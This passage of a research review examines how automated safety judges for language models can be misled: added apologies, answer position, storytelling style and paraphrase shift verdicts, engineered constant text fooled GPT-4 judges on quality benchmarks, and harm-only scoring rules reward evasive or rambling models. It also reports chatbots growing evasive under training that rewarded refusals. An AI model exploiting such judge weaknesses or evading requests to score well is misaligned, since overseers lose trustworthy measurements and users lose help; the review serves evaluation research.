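Those figures describe an extreme case, where one model adds an apology to every response and the other adds none. Suppose instead that model A adds a needless apology to 40% of its responses and model B to 10%. If the effect is proportional to the difference, A's win rate rises by about 4.5 percentage points, which equals 31 Elo points if the models start even. That could still reorder models with similar ratings, but not models that are far apart. To estimate the effect for real models, we would need to know how often each one apologises and then complies anyway, which the experiment does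 not measure.

Tie-test scores poorly predict how far win rates will move, so an evaluator who wants to know how a feature affects a ranking needs the win-rate test. Llama 3 70B favoured apologies more than Llama 3 8B in the tie test (66 points against 48), but its win rates moved half as much (6 points against 12). Mistral Large scored 39 in the tie test, but its win rates moved by only 1 point.

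Command R was the only judge that clearly disfavoured apologies. Adding them to one model's responses lowered that model's win rate by 8 percentage points. If two models started level, the one with added apologies would fall 56 Elo points behind with Command R as judge, but move 108 points ahead with GPT-4 Turbo. The two judges would therefore rank the same pair in opposite orders, even though the apologies don't change the harmful content.

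### Position, citations and length

Position moved win rates more than any other feature. When the order changed, Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts shifted towards the second response by 29 points and GPT-4o mini's by 23 points. Llama 3 70B's verdicts shifted towards the first response by 18 points.

Judges that handled identical responses well could still have a strong position bias when comparing different ones. GPT-4o scored 0 in the tie test but shifted by 15 points in the win-rate test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that a capable judge can easily recognise identical responses and declare a tie, but that this does not help it when the responses differ. Command R favoured the second of two identical responses by 36 points but showed no shift in the win-rate test.

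Position bias is the easiest of these errors to cancel, since the evaluator controls the order. If two models are equally safe but order changes their win rates by 29 percentage points, each wins about 64.5% of comparisons when it comes second and 35.5% when it comes first. Always putting model A second would make it appear 104 Elo points ahead, but averaging over both orders gives each model a 50% win rate. Evaluators can't cancel the effect of an apology this way, because the apology is part of the model's response.

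Fake citations lowered win rates or left them unchanged with every judge. The largest drops were 8 points with Command R and 7 with GPT-4o. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant count this as an error and do not settle on a cause. Some of the drop may be sound judgment, because a false claim with an invented source can do more damage than the same claim alone. The shift is more likely to be an error when the request is for something like an insult, where a citation adds little.

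Changing the length of an answer moved no win rate by more than 2 points, and neither did adding an offer of further help. In research on general quality, longer answers often have an advantage, but they may also contain more information, whereas the rewriting here was meant to keep the meaning the same. However, the authors checked the rewritten responses only informally, and Command R may have favoured text in its own style when it acted as judge.

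### Agreement with people did not predict robustness

Choosing a judge by how often it agrees with people, as evaluators usually do, would not have protected them from these errors. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large agreed with people at almost the same rate (67% and 68%), yet apologies shifted win rates by 15 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and by 1 point when Mistral Large was. Across all eleven judges in the table, the Spearman correlation between agreement with people and the size of this shift is about 0.10.

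Judges that agreed more with people were, if anything, more affected by the order of the answers (correlation about 0.60). With only eleven judges, many of them closely related, this could be chance.

Agreement with human labels is weak evidence that a judge is reliable, partly because the human-labelled responses may themselves contain the misleading feature. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a dataset in which 80% of the safe responses include an apology. A judge that only looked for apologies would agree with people most of the time, and nobody would notice the flaw until a model apologised and then gave a harmful answer.

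The treatment of ties may also have weakened the link. Command R Plus was nearly perfect in the tie test on every feature, but it shared the lowest agreement with people, at 62%. A judge that readily declares ties does well when every correct answer is a tie, but worse when compared with annotators whose instructions discouraged ties.

Larger models were not reliably more robust judges. In the Llama, Command, Mistral and Claude families, apologies shifted the win rates assigned by the smaller judge more than those assigned by the larger one, but answer position had a greater effect on the larger judge in Llama, Command and Mistral.

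### What juries repaired

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into juries that decided by majority vote. One jury contained the larger models and another the smaller ones. A third, called "Strong", consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose Command R Plus for its resistance to added features, and the other two because their verdicts agreed well with people's and their position biases were opposite and similar in size.

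The Strong jury was the most robust of the three in both tests and much less sensitive than most single judges, though apologies and position still affected its verdicts. Its agreement with people was 70%, about the same as that of its best members.

This is consistent with how a majority vote works. Sonnet's preference for the second response can offset Llama's preference for the first. But both favour apologies, and Command R Plus has no strong opposite preference to balance them, so that error remains after the vote. The result may also make the jury look slightly better than it is, because the authors chose its members based on how those models performed in these same tests. A fair check would use new prompts, and preferably features not used in the selection.

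### Changing the style of a whole response

A real model is more likely to have a consistent style than to attach the same sentence to every response. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how style affects four open-source safety classifiers from 2024, all pointwise judges. They took 100 responses, half of which a majority of human raters had judged harmful, and had another language model rewrite each one as a bullet-point list, in a formal news tone and as a story. They told the model to keep the meaning and all the information.

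New annotators then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels. They agreed with those labels on 99 to 100% of responses, so the rewriting had barely changed what people considered harmful. This check matters because rewriting a response, unlike adding an apology, could easily remove some of its harmful detail.

Storytelling had the largest effect on the classifiers:

| Judge | False negative rate, original | False negative rate, story | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, story |
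|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful stories, compared with 6 of the 50 originals, which raised its false negative rate by 0.24. It missed 12 in the news style. Bullet points made little difference to any of the four classifiers, and slightly improved their accuracy. The samples are small, so each response changes the rate by two percentage points, and WildGuard's rise of 0.10 amounts to five responses.

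The HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell by only 8 percentage points on stories, from 83% to 75%, because it missed more harmful stories but wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. Accuracy understates much of the problem, since both changes make a model that writes stories look safer. If these error rates held in general, a plain-style model that gave harmful responses to half of all prompts would have 55% of its responses flagged. A storytelling model would have to give harmful responses to 82% of prompts to be flagged as often, so the classifier could rank the more harmful model as safer.

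Llama Guard 3 would bias the ranking in the opposite direction, because it flagged more of the harmless stories than of the harmless originals. The direction of the error depends on the judge, as it does with apologies.

Eiras and colleagues also found that deliberate attempts to deceive a judge can work far better than a change of style. In one case, such an attempt made a classifier label every harmful response as safe.

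Even ordinary rewording can change a verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a safety classifier gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Models often reuse the same wording when they refuse, so an error like this could affect every refusal by one model and none by another.

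They tested six classifiers on automatically paraphrased responses, using two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. When a classifier had been confident that the original response was unsafe, at least one paraphrase changed its verdict to safe in 36 to 75% of cases. When it had been confident that the original was safe, at least one paraphrase changed its verdict to unsafe in less than 1% of cases.

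These flip rates are higher than the risk for any single response, because a set of paraphrases counts as flipped if even one verdict changes. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning. The paraphrases had no new human labels like those that Eiras and colleagues collected, so some of the flips may be correct responses to a change in content. Training the classifiers to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the variation by about 58%.

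### Results with newer judges

No one appears to have published a repeat of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's pairwise safety tests with judges from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is a pointwise experiment in *Style Over Substance*, by Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026). Three of its eight judges were released in 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b). They added fixed text before or after 600 otherwise unchanged responses, half of them harmful and half refusals. They also had most of the judges score the original responses three times to see how often verdicts changed without any added text.

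Most judges barely moved, but a few had large weaknesses:

| Judge | Opening refusal | Claim of educational purpose | Disagreement with itself on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

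The two middle columns give the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged without the added text but passed with it. For Llama Guard 4, the last column comes from repeats on altered responses. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, the share for GPT-4o mini fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%, so these errors are systematic, not random.

An opening refusal or a claim of educational purpose arguably changes more than the tone, because it adds a new claim. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported separately on additions that make no new claim, such as a disclaimer or a moral reflection. These changed 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% of any other language-model judge's. The apology in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment also states that the chatbot cannot respond, so an apologetic tone alone may not have the same large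 effect.

Two annotators, one of them an author, reviewed a sample with 100 changed verdicts. According to the human labels, the judge was wrong in 90 of them. In the other 10, the original benchmark had labelled a harmful response as a refusal.

The same added text also changed the judge's verdicts on some models' responses more often than on others'. The opening refusal changed GPT-4o mini's verdict on 39% of the harmful responses by Vicuna-13B and 26% of those by Llama-2-7B, but on only 8% of those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So even if all four models had opened with refusals equally often, the judge would have missed a larger share of the harmful responses from Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B.

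Zhou and colleagues could not show that the added text reordered the models. The four models' harmful responses came from a collection of successful attacks, and the language-model judges flagged 93 to 100% of them, so the models' rates barely differed. When they resampled the responses without any added text, six of the seven judges each named the same safest model in only 39 to 85% of resamples, and different judges favoured different models. Testing for reversals would require models whose harmful response rates are further apart.

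In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested larger general-purpose judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on changes in layout, wording and length. They describe the judges as robust on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS, but the study is less informative because it used only ten responses from each.

Their scores measure how often a verdict matched the expected label, so they mix ordinary mistakes with mistakes that the change caused. On HarmBench, the judges averaged only 68% on exact duplicates, 72% on paraphrases and 50 to 62% on the three layout changes. On FORTRESS, they did better on layout changes than on paraphrases. This difference between the benchmarks may be noise, because there were so few responses.

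Position bias clearly persists in some newer models, although the evidence comes from comparisons of general quality, not safety. *BayesJudge* (2026) had judges compare pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 conflicting pairs and favoured the second position much less. Haiku 4.5 was among the most robust judges in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, so a judge that is robust to added text may still be sensitive to order.

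### Whether judges can recognise harm

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant conclude that judges rely on statistical correlations more than on a learned notion of safety. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) takes a similar view of their results and those of Eiras and colleagues, describing the problem as one of discriminant validity, which is a measure's ability to distinguish what it is meant to capture from things that tend to occur with it. Refusals and safety usually occur together, so a judge that detects refusals can appear to detect harm.

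Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion is too broad. They tested GPT-4o mini as a judge with two sets of grading instructions. The longer set told it to assess content instead of tone and to flag harmful detail after a refusal, but an opening refusal still changed 19.9% of its correct verdicts. The figure fell to 1.7% with the shorter set, which told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific harmful content. The same model could recognise the harm in nearly all of these responses, but whether it did depended largely on how the instructions were worded.

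Instructions may work less well when they conflict with what the judge has learned. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, safety definitions that differed from the usual ones, but the judges mostly kept to their own idea of what is unsafe. An instruction to ignore tone agrees with that idea, which may be why it worked for GPT-4o mini. Alloula and colleagues also attached explanations of unfamiliar terms to the wrong prompts, and the judges' performance did not drop notably. Added text seems to mislead judges mainly when it resembles something that usually accompanies a safe response, not simply because it is irrelevant.

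## Comparisons of scoring rules for evasive and off-topic answers

Adding an apology to a harmful response doesn't make it safer, so a judge that rewards the apology is plainly wrong. The right verdict is harder to determine for evasive and off-topic responses. An evasive response avoids the request without clearly refusing or answering it. For example, a model might answer the request for chemtrail tweets with "That's a big topic. What else can I help you with?" An off-topic response might be a soup recipe or a string of unconnected words. Both kinds of response avoid spreading the conspiracy theory, but they don't help the user or explain what is wrong with the request.

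How evasive and off-topic answers should rank depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. They are as good as a careful refusal when judged on which response does less harm, but worse when judged on which model handles harmful requests better.

A judge that flags the soup recipe as harmful has misapplied its rule. A judge can also apply its rule correctly and still produce a misleading safety ranking, because the rule measures something other than safety. Comparing the judge's verdicts with labels from people who carefully follow the same rule can reveal only the first problem, since people who follow an unsuitable rule will reach the same verdicts as a judge that applies it correctly.

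### A change of instructions at Anthropic

The clearest example of a scoring rule changing a safety ranking comes from an Anthropic study with human raters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful behaviour and at each turn picked the more harmful of two responses. Anthropic used these choices to train a preference model, which predicts the response that raters would favour, and then trained chatbots to score well on it.

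The paper acknowledges that, under this rule, a reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. Some early chatbots recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The data also gave these chatbots little guidance on how to refuse well, because workers continued each conversation with the more harmful response.

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, changed the instructions for comparing finished models. If two responses were similarly harmless, workers now had to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent one to the more evasive one. The paper also counts curt refusals like "I can't answer that" as evasive.

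The main comparison involved four types of model, each with 52 billion parameters. Anthropic trained one on human ratings of helpfulness alone. It trained another, the HH model, on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness, with the harmlessness ratings collected under the old rule. For the two Constitutional AI models, the harmlessness ratings came from a language model applying a list of written principles. Crowdworkers made 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 saved versions of the models, including some smaller ones, and Bai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores.

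Bai and colleagues also scored the harmfulness of each 52-billion-parameter model on its own, using an absolute scale. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had earlier asked people attacking a chatbot to rate, from 0 to 4, how well they had succeeded in making it say something bad (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). Bai and colleagues trained a language model to predict this rating and averaged its predictions over 256 responses to each of 64 prompts. This score favours evasive models, because an attacker who gets only evasive replies has failed.

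The two measures gave conflicting results for the HH model. Its absolute harmfulness fell over the course of training, but its harmlessness Elo score declined in the later stages. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model grew more evasive and that the workers marked it down for this, as instructed. The ratings used to train the model had rewarded evasion.

This explanation is plausible, but the study was not a controlled test of the instructions. Anthropic had also switched to a different pool of crowdworkers, and the workers wrote their own prompts for the Elo comparisons, whereas the absolute scores came from a fixed set of prompts. The absolute scores are also imperfect because they are a model's predictions of ratings on which people often disagree. When Ganguli and colleagues had several people rate the same conversations, agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is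 perfect, or 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure.

### Opposite orders for the same three models

A year later, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) reported a stronger case in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They trained three 175-billion-parameter models from the same starting point and on the same prompts, varying only the preference model that scored responses during training. One was a standard Constitutional AI model. For the other two, the preference model learned from an AI's verdicts on which responses were best for humanity, and for one of these it also learned from human ratings of helpfulness.

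By the end of training, the harmlessness Elo scores and the absolute scores put the three models in opposite orders:

| Model | Harmlessness Elo, human raters | Absolute harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Constitutional AI | Safest, by a small margin | Least safe |
| Good for humanity, with helpfulness ratings | Second | Second |
| Good for humanity, without helpfulness ratings | Least safe | Safest |

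The model without helpfulness ratings changed rank because it became evasive. After about 250 training steps, its harmlessness Elo score was as good as the standard model's, but with further training it became less helpful and its Elo score fell. In a typical reply to a question about protecting something essential to its survival, it said it was not designed to give such advice, recommended human experts and offered to discuss another topic.

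Kundu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two scores to the instruction to penalise evasiveness. They conclude that the scores measure different notions of harmfulness and need not be correlated. Human raters who placed the evasive model last were following the instructions, so they were not necessarily making mistakes. The name "harmlessness Elo" is misleading because the score also depends on how well a model engages with the user.

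An automated judge that follows the same instruction should rank models in the same way, but a different prompt could make it favour evasion. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a response is harmful. Its prompt mentions offensive content, help with dangerous or illegal acts, and careless advice on sensitive matters, but not evasion, so a model that dodged every question would always pass.

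Penalising evasion has its own side effects. Bai and colleagues found that their Constitutional AI models were virtually never evasive, but that models trained for too long could be overly harsh or add stock phrases telling users they were valued and cared for. Raters who prefer engaged responses might reward some of this text even though it doesn't make the responses safer.

### Constant answers that won on quality benchmarks

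An off-topic response can also win because the judge has misapplied a clear rule. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* with a "null model", a program that gives the same response to every prompt. They entered it in AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. All three benchmarks measure general quality, not safety.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the null model's constant text had a win rate below 1% when it simply praised itself or asked the judge to choose it. The judge detected that such text didn't answer the question.

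The result was quite different when the researchers engineered the constant text to mislead the judge:

| Benchmark | Engineered constant text | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

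An unadjusted win rate of 76.9% corresponds to a lead of about 209 Elo points over the GPT-4 opponent. The length adjustment, meant to keep long responses from having an unfair advantage, raised the win rate further because the constant text was short. The researchers had developed the text on a public set of prompts instead of the benchmarks' own, so keeping the test prompts secret would not have prevented this result.

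These win rates show how badly a judge can fail when someone tries to deceive it, but not how often ordinary incoherent responses win. The results below 1% are closer to that case and suggest that a judge comparing quality usually recognises irrelevant text.

In a safety comparison, the same constant text might win without deceiving the judge. If the rule compares only how harmful the responses are, a program that answers every dangerous request with "Pick me!" is never harmful, so it ties with every safe response and beats every harmful one, and a judge that ranked it first would be applying the rule correctly.

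### Harmless text counted as a successful attack

Judges can also wrongly count useless text as harmful. This often happens in studies of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. These studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. The simplest evaluator searches the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It would therefore count an off-topic answer without those phrases, such as a soup recipe, as a success.

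*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. Refusal-phrase matching counts this as a successful attack, though a person might well decide the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone.

A review of 76 studies of red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, found that only five developed their own definition of harmfulness. Another 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the model that acted as judge, and 23 gave none. To score responses, 39 studies used classifiers, 35 used language models, 14 matched refusal phrases and 13 used human annotation. Many studies used more than one method, and the definitions also overlapped. In most of these studies, the classification of evasive, incoherent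 and joking responses therefore depended on the judge model or an earlier source rather than the researchers' own definition.

To see how much this choice matters, Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators on the same responses, using 520 harmful requests, two attacks and two fairly old models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One attack, GCG, adds text to the prompt that a program has optimised to get past the model's training. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses to this attack, following a written guideline, and judged 48 of them harmful. The eight evaluators agreed on all but 112 of the 1,040.

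| Evaluator | Harmful responses missed, out of 48 | Other responses counted as harmful, out of 992 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

Refusal-phrase matching counted 68 responses as successful attacks, but the annotator did not consider 27 of them (40%) harmful. Because harmful responses were rare, a false positive rate below 3% was enough to inflate the count this much.

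The other four evaluators were GPT-4o with different judge prompts. The one that agreed best with the annotator used a list of harm criteria and gave a yes-or-no verdict. Its agreement was 0.81, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5. The same scores gave a success rate of 4.6% when a 3 or higher counted as harmful and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

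The choice of evaluator could also change which model looked safer. According to the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's, a difference that could be due to chance. With the HarmBench classifier, the rates were 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, so Llama-3 looked safer. With OpenAI Moderation, they were 3.5% and 7.7%, so Llama-2 looked safer. Only the OpenAI Moderation difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

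The HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation disagreed partly because they follow different rules and partly because they make different mistakes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 harmful responses by Llama-3, 14 of which answered requests for misinformation such as fake reviews. The classifier requires a response to be an unambiguous example of the requested behaviour, which may be stricter than the annotator's rule. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's responses. Refusal-phrase matching identified 32 of those as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. OpenAI Moderation reads the response without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. This is a mistake under any of the rules discussed here, and it would penalise a model for explaining its refusals.

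The human labels also depend on a rule. Under the guideline, step-by-step instructions for weapons or hacking counted as harmful even if they would not work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm. A researcher who cares only about real danger would label instructions that don't work differently, and an annotator without the right expertise might not notice that they don't work. Because a single person made the labels, Wan and colleagues treat them as one reference point rather than as the truth.

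Changing the evaluator did not reverse larger differences. The second attack edits the model itself to suppress refusals, and its measured success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's under all eight evaluators. Benchmarks such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT (both 2024) avoid part of the problem by having everyone use the same evaluator. This makes results easier to compare, but every ranking then depends on that evaluator's scoring rule.

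### One set of responses, three rankings

A small invented example shows how much the rule can matter even when the judge makes no mistakes. Three models respond to the same 100 harmful requests:

- The refuser complies with 6 requests and plainly refuses the other 94.
- The evader complies with 2 requests and changes the subject on the other 98.
- The rambler produces incoherent text every time.

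At most one model complies with each request. Each pair of models is compared on all 100 prompts, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Model | Less harmful | Less harmful and not evasive | Valid answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | 3rd (47.5%) | 1st (94%) | 1st (won 2 of 2) |
| Evader | 2nd (50.5%) | 3rd (27.5%) | 2nd (lost 2 of 2) |
| Rambler | 1st (52%) | 2nd (28.5%) | No ranking |

Under the "less harmful" rule, models with fewer harmful responses rank higher, so the rambler comes first. The scores are close because almost every comparison is a tie. The rambler beats the refuser on 6 prompts and ties on 94, for a win rate of 53% and a lead of 21 Elo points.

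Under the second rule, the judge first checks for harm and, if neither response is harmful, prefers the less evasive one. Incoherent text counts as evasive, so the evader and the rambler usually tie. The refuser now beats each of them on 94 prompts, a lead of about 478 Elo points. Although evasiveness is only a tie-breaker, it decides most comparisons because most pairs contain no harmful response. As models become safer, this kind of Elo score increasingly measures how they refuse instead of how often they do harm.

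The third rule keeps only pairs in which each response plainly refuses or plainly complies. The evader gave two such responses, both harmful. The rambler gave none, so it drops out of the ranking. The refuser wins every remaining comparison, although the evader did less harm overall, so a Bradley–Terry fit can't give a finite estimate of the refuser's lead.

Judge errors also matter more under some rules than others. If the judge wrongly flags 7 of the rambler's 100 responses as harmful, the rambler falls from first to last under the "less harmful" rule. Under the second rule, the same 7 errors leave the refuser far ahead, and only the other two models swap places. The "less harmful" rule measures safety most directly, but its rankings are the most sensitive to judge errors when harmful responses are rare.

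### Ties, exclusion or a separate category

The most literal way to apply a harm-only rule is to declare a tie when neither response is harmful. This keeps every prompt in the comparison, and a judge's style preferences cannot affect those pairs. However, a few harmful responses then decide the whole ranking, as in the example, and a model can do very well by never saying anything useful.

The evaluator must then decide how to handle ties. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, Anthropic dropped comparisons from its training data when the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so the data contained no ties. Dropping ties from a ranking can greatly exaggerate small differences. For example, suppose we convert the labels from Wan and colleagues into pairwise results, assuming that the attacks on the two models succeeded on unrelated prompts. If ties count as half a win, Llama-2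 is about 15 Elo points ahead of Llama-3 according to OpenAI Moderation and about 9 points behind according to the HarmBench classifier. Dropping ties widens both gaps to nearly 150 points without changing which model leads under each judge.

Excluding evasive and off-topic responses makes sense when they result from a technical fault, such as a cut-off response or the wrong prompt, because they are then little evidence of how the model handles harmful requests. Exclusion is risky when the model normally evades. In the example, it removed the evader's 98 harmless responses and left only its two harmful ones. A different model might evade the most dangerous requests and answer the easier ones, and exclusion would then make it look better than it should. Exclusion also leaves some pairs of models with far fewer comparisons than others, and this imbalance can allow random errors to produce a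 wrong ranking.

A separate category keeps this information. The evaluator reports how often each model gives a harmful response, a plain refusal, an evasive response or an off-topic one, and ranks the models only on harm. A reader would see that the rambling model gave no harmful responses and also never produced a coherent one. However, the judge has more distinctions to make and can get each of them wrong. The categories also need careful definitions, since Bai and colleagues would call "I can't answer that" evasive while a refusal-phrase matcher would count it as a refusal. Some readers also want a single ranking of overall quality, which separate figures don't provide.

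None of these studies compares the three options directly, so the choice depends on argument and arithmetic. For most safety rankings, a separate category seems best. Ties are a reasonable way to calculate the harm ranking itself, if the evaluator reports how many there were. If evasion ought to count against a model, the evaluator can score it separately, as Anthropic did with helpfulness. However, Anthropic also penalised evasiveness in its harmlessness score, so an evasive model could lose points on both.

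Including a fixed refusal among the competitors would make any of these rankings easier to interpret. Kundu and colleagues did this when an automated judge scored their models on 65 questions about traits such as a desire for power. They gave the reply "I can't help you with that" an Elo score of zero, so a positive score meant the judge preferred a model's answers to that refusal.

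## Audits of safety judges against human labels

An audit tests whether a judge flags what its scoring rule requires in a real evaluation. People label a sample of the responses, and researchers compare those labels with the judge's. Unlike the experiments with apologies and storytelling, an audit counts the errors that occur in the evaluation itself. With enough labels, researchers can count them separately for each model and each kind of harm.

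A ranking depends on the judge's error rates for each model. Suppose models A and B both respond harmfully to 20% of prompts, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless responses from each. If it catches 90% of A's harmful responses but only 60% of B's, it flags 22% of A's responses and 16% of B's, so B looks safer. The judge's overall sensitivity of 75% does not show that it misses more of B's harmful responses.

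### Four judges and 6,642 responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint, audits four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on the outputs of attacks. The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench's test set and used five attack methods (direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR) to put them to four open-weight models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B).

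People rated each response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. An attempt to comply counted as harmful even if the instructions would fail in practice. The researchers rated 2,370 responses themselves, and annotators from the labelling service Labelbox rated the other 4,272 after passing a ten-example quiz. The researchers checked 90 of the assignments and found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

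The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, but gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 responses. The ratings also support the counts, because 1 was the most common rating and 5 the least common.

To compare accuracy across models and attacks, the researchers used a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack. A judge that guesses or flags everything would be right about half the time on this subset. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on direct prompting was 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma. Direct prompting was among the hardest attacks to judge on Llama-3.1-8B but considerably easier on Gemma, so difficulty depended on the combination of attack and model. Accuracy also varied between harm categories,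 and smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge on average.

A badly chosen threshold can make a judge look worse than it is. The researchers therefore also calculated the AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 with GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 with GCG, so no threshold would have made it reliable on those responses.

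### How hard the sample was

The paper concludes that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial safety evaluations. This is a fair description of the labelled responses, but they differ from what an evaluation ordinarily produces because the researchers first ran another judge, a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, over all the responses and asked people to label only the ones it flagged. They did this because Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and most fail.

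The filter removed most of the easy cases. Suppose an evaluation produces 1,000 responses. StrongREJECT flags 100 of them, of which 22 are harmful, and the other 900 are plain refusals. A second judge marks all the refusals as safe and guesses at random on the flagged responses. It is right on 50% of the labelled sample but on 95% of the whole evaluation, and its Youden's J is 0 on the sample and 0.46 overall. The same judge could therefore do well in an ordinary validation and no better than chance in this audit. Only 11 of the 50 responses it flags are harmful, and its guesses would still affect a ranking, because plain refusals tie with each other and the result depends on the flagged responses.

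Because of the filter, nobody labelled the harmful responses that StrongREJECT didn't flag, so the audit can't show how many there were or whether the other judges would have caught them. The filter also puts judges that resemble StrongREJECT at a disadvantage. A judge that always gave the same verdict as StrongREJECT would flag every response in the balanced subset and score exactly 50%, however well it did elsewhere.

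Mistakes in the human labels probably don't explain the low scores. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, about a fifth of the responses labelled harmful would really be harmless, because harmless responses were much more common. Even then, a perfect judge would score about 90% on the balanced subset.

Judges did better on another deliberately difficult sample. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes an audit of 240 responses that oversampled cases where automatic judges disagreed. After two raters resolved their differences, 132 responses were clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of these (78%) and Llama Guard on 102 (77%). These figures exclude the hardest cases to judge, because the other 108 responses were ambiguous or only partly compliant.

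### The attack that fell from first to last

Researchers usually count an attack as successful on a request if the judge flags any response the attack produced. More attempts therefore make it more likely that a false positive counts as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses.

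*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false positives by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In the case it highlights, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest afterwards. For example, a hypothetical attack with a 90% success rate and a precision of 20% drops to 18%, while one with a 50% success rate and a precision of 60% drops only to 30%. This ranking compares attacks, but two models can also change places if the judge's precision differs between them.

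Multiplying the flagged share by precision corrects for false positives but not for harmful responses that the judge missed. If the judge caught 40% of the harmful responses from the first attack in the example and 90% of those from the second, the true rates would be 45% and 33%, and the first attack would rank first again. Some estimators use both error rates, but they require human labels for responses that the judge did not flag.

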